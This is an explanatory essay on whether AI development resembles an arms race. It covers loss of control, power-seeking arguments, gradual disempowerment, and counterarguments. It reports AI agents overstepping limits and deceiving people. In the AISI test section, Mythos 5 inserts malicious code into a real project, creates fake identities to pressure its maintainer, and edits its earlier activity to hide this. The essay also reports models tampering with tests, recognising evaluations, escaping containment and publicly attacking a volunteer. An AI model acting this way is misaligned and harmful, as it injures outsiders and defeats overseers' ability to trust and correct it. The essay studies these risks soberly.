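A country, a company or a group of plotters can hold power through AI only if the AI does what they tell it to. Cold War missiles had no aims of their own, so they could not take power from the countries that built them. Some people worry that a superintelligence could take power from its makers, and this is where the comparison with an arms race is weakest.

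Rendall and colleagues think an AI race carries a "triple risk". A country that joins the race might lose to its rival, set off a war, or build an AI that nobody can control. Earlier arms races also carried the risks of defeat and war, but the risk of losing control is new, and a country that wins the race still faces it.

### How people could lose control

The argument begins with training, because developers can't simply write a goal into a modern AI model. Instead, they reward the behaviour they want, and training adjusts the model to produce more of it. But the reward is only a rough measure of what they want. If a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of tests, the model may learn to write good code, or it may learn to tamper with the tests. Rendall and colleagues cite cases in which models knowingly broke rules to get a reward.

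Good behaviour also doesn't show the reason for it. A bank clerk who never steals may be honest or may just know about the cameras. Similarly, a model that has learned to help people and one that has learned to get its trainers' approval could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. Tests may not distinguish the two, because frontier models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

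According to this argument, a system with the wrong goals would probably seek power, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, more computers and no risk of being shut down. It wouldn't have to hate people. Rendall and colleagues quote the physicist Stephen Hawking, who compared humans to ants whose anthill an engineer floods, without malice, to build a hydroelectric dam. The system wouldn't have to be conscious either, just as a chess program can beat people without feeling anything.

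If a less capable system misbehaved, people could switch it off and retrain it. A superintelligence would have a reason to prevent this and would probably be able to. It could copy itself to other computers or persuade its operators to leave it running. Lukas Gloor, a researcher whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that it could also send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A government that feared losing the race might be especially likely to accept.

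People and AI could also end up in a security dilemma. If people thought an AI might soon be too strong to stop, they would want to shut it down while they still could. If the AI expected this, it would have a reason to act first.

The argument depends on all of these claims. People could probably stop a system with the wrong goals if it was no cleverer than they were, and they wouldn't need to stop a superintelligence that had the right goals. In the 2023 expert survey, 40% of respondents thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence that year and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that such AI posed a large risk to human survival or that it posed none.

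Racing leaves less time to solve these problems and means that more developers have to get the answer right. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system is safe to run. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one runs it. Rendall and colleagues call this the "unilateralist's curse", because the least cautious developer decides for everybody.

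### Why the winner might lose too

In *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, which Time published in 2023, Katja Grace argues that hurrying to build AI could be a mistake even for a country that cared only about itself. In an ordinary arms race, a country that gets far enough ahead wins, but in an AI race it could lose control of the AI it built. The AI might then win, and the country would lose along with everybody else.

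Grace compares the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by walking carefully. One person knows that running might break the ice, but he thinks Bob might be about to run and would be less careful than he would.

This reasoning has some merit. Suppose a careful developer would have a 10% chance of losing control of its AI, and a careless one a 30% chance. If the careless developer will build the AI anyway, the world is safer if the careful one builds it first. But suppose competition makes the careless developer hurry, raising its risk to 50%, and each is equally likely to win. The overall risk then averages 30%, the same as if the careful developer had stayed out of the race. If the careful developer hurries too, and its own risk rises, then joining the race has made the world less safe.

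Grace adds that the people in the race have different interests from everyone else. Most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but the companies' researchers and investors might care a lot, and might accept dangers that the public wouldn't.

If alignment turned out to be easy, though, the race would have a human winner. Whether AI is like an arms race therefore depends partly on how hard alignment is, which neither the US nor the Chinese government knows yet.

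The shared danger also gives rivals a reason to help each other. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues want countries to share solutions to alignment in the same way, since no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. However, a method that makes AI more obedient could also make it more useful to a rival's army, whereas permissive action links don't make warheads more powerful.

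### Losing power without a revolt

AI systems might also end up with most of the power without disobeying anyone. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments and economies need human work. In the United States, pay for work is about 60% of national income, and consumer spending is about 70%. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for one another. If AI did the work, people would earn less and have less influence over what the economy produced.

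Competition would push firms to hand more decisions to AI. A company whose managers check every decision its AI makes would be slower than a rival that doesn't do this, and might go out of business. People would also stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, leaving firms with fewer qualified people to hire and another reason to use AI.

States face the same pressure from one another. A general who insists that officers approve every attack may worry that the enemy's machines will fire first, and a finance minister may worry that the country's economy will grow more slowly than one managed by AI. Each decision to give AI a little more control could be sensible on its own, so there might be no single person to blame and no obvious moment to stop.

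Suppose a government gets 85% of its revenue by taxing people's work and spending, and 15% from AI companies. Diverting electricity from homes and ordinary businesses to data centres would make people 10% poorer and AI companies 10% richer. If tax receipts move in line with incomes, the government would lose 8.5% of its revenue and gain 1.5%, so it has a good financial reason not to divert the electricity.

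Years later, AI does most of the work, and AI companies provide 80% of the government's revenue. The same measure would now cost the government 2% of its revenue and add 8%. The government has also replaced most of its soldiers and police with machines, which don't have families among the people getting poorer. If people protest, AI surveillance can help the government stop the protest before it grows. People can still vote, but their new ministers will rely on the same AI systems to draft laws and explain them.

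States that live on oil revenue give some idea of what this might be like. Kulveit and colleagues point out that such governments depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the armed forces loyal. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, so good institutions may survive a change in where the money comes from. Norway does, however, still need its citizens to work, pay taxes and serve in its army.

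In the example, the owners of the AI companies would probably hold the power at first. But if AI systems made decisions too quickly and in too much detail for anyone to follow, the owners would just approve whatever the systems recommended. This could happen even if every system did what its own user asked, so Kulveit and colleagues think aligning individual systems isn't enough. People might stay rich but have little say over their future, or AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy until they struggled to afford necessities.

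*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* assume that AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. Voters would probably notice job losses long before governments stopped needing voters, and they could demand a share of AI profits or a rule that humans hold certain offices. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Voters might also accept fewer safeguards if they thought another country was about to overtake theirs.

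### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked AI agents to find a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, after deliberately giving them internet access and switching off their safeguards against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

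In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, and when someone publicly challenged the code, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

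AISI's own mistakes contributed, because faulty instructions in some runs led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by legitimate means. Nobody had told it to deceive people or told it not to, and in some runs it misbehaved even though it had the instructions it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

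Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, looked at whether Mythos 5 had mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. They recreated the moment before the attack with a simulated internet, and edited the model's summary of its earlier work to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person. With 16 such edits, Mythos 5 usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm someone real. But it attacked every time they let it continue the task. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts.

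Mythos 5 also gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that an AI ran the project because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, but human programmers who use Claude have such files too. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model continue. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was to finish the task.

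They then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The other six did so in 8% or less, and two never did. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that the results were fabricated. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected more often that someone was testing their alignment. It is therefore unclear whether they have become better behaved or only better at recognising tests.

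### What the incidents say about superintelligence

Developers have reported similar failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of real companies or organisations during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but someone had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no other case as serious.

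Anthropic (2026) also ran simulations with models from six developers to look for harmful behaviour by AI agents. It mentions a real case in which a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing graphs, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to make him change his mind.

These cases support the part of the argument about training. Some models deceived or attacked people to finish a task, even though their developers had tried to teach them to be honest and harmless. The cases also show that a model can recognise in conversation that an action is harmful and take it anyway, so developers can't reliably predict how a model will act by asking it about right and wrong.

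The evidence for the rest of the argument is much weaker. Mythos 5 sought fake accounts and access to other computers for a task that AISI had set, and there is no sign that it was pursuing power for a purpose of its own. Its agents did not try to break out of their test environment. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested four earlier frontier models for sabotage of safety research and confirmed no instances.

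It isn't clear whether more capable models will behave worse. AISI analysed cheating in hacking tests and found that every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, but more capable models didn't do so more often. Training seemed to matter more than ability. But when Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in the simulated scenarios, its reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles, such as failing to create an account, which a more capable model might have overcome.

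A superintelligence might also be much harder to catch. A human maintainer spotted the malicious code in July, and Järviniemi and colleagues could study the attack because Mythos 5 wrote out its reasoning. If a system wrote code that no human could understand, or hid its reasoning, people might not notice anything wrong. But nobody can use tests of Mythos 5 to measure how a superintelligence would behave.

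### Reasons to doubt an AI takeover

Some philosophers deny that "AI will seek power" follows from "power would be useful". *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that these are separate claims, and that writers who warn about AI often defend the claim that power would be useful but assume that AI will seek it. Money would help most people achieve many of their goals, but plenty don't spend their lives pursuing it. An AI might similarly have goals that include staying within its instructions.

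Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for many goals but doubts that we can predict much from it. We often can't say which of two options brings more power without knowing what the AI wants. Controlling a television station might give an AI more power than controlling a chip factory if it wanted to change people's opinions, but less if it wanted to run more copies of itself. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. His doubts therefore apply least to the kind of superintelligence that people imagine at the end of the race.

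Others expect AI to remain a tool. The agents in July could reach the maintainer only because AISI had connected them to the internet, though in the OpenAI case the agents found their own way out of containment. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* quotes Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that the year's incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". If Martin is right, better engineering could prevent most incidents like these, and developers could keep AI under close control for as long as they wanted to.

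That is plausible for today's systems. But customers will pay more for an agent that needs less supervision, and an army may want a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio link. So AI will remain a tool only if people turn down some profitable and militarily useful systems, which is harder in a race. James Fearon also questions whether anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that is, by hypothesis, beyond our imagination. Rendall and colleagues reply that being hard to conceive of doesn't make something unlikely. Viruses, for example, were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, but they existed.

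People who think human misuse is the greater danger can cite a long historical record. Dictators have existed for thousands of years, and we don't need a theory about machine goals to explain why someone would want an obedient army. People who hold this view may well be right about the next few years, and they can also point out that successful alignment makes misuse easier.

Better alignment can still reduce the total risk, but how much depends on the chance of misuse. Suppose there is a 20% chance that people lose control of superintelligence, and a 10% chance that somebody uses it to seize power if they keep control. The total risk of either disaster is 28%. If better alignment cut the chance of losing control to 5%, misuse would become slightly more likely, but the total would fall to 14.5%. If the chance of misuse when people keep control were 90%, the same improvement would cut the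 total only from 92% to 90.5%. Someone who expects the winner of the race to be a tyrant therefore has little reason to care whether the tyrant's AI is obedient, and a strong reason to want limits on who can build it.
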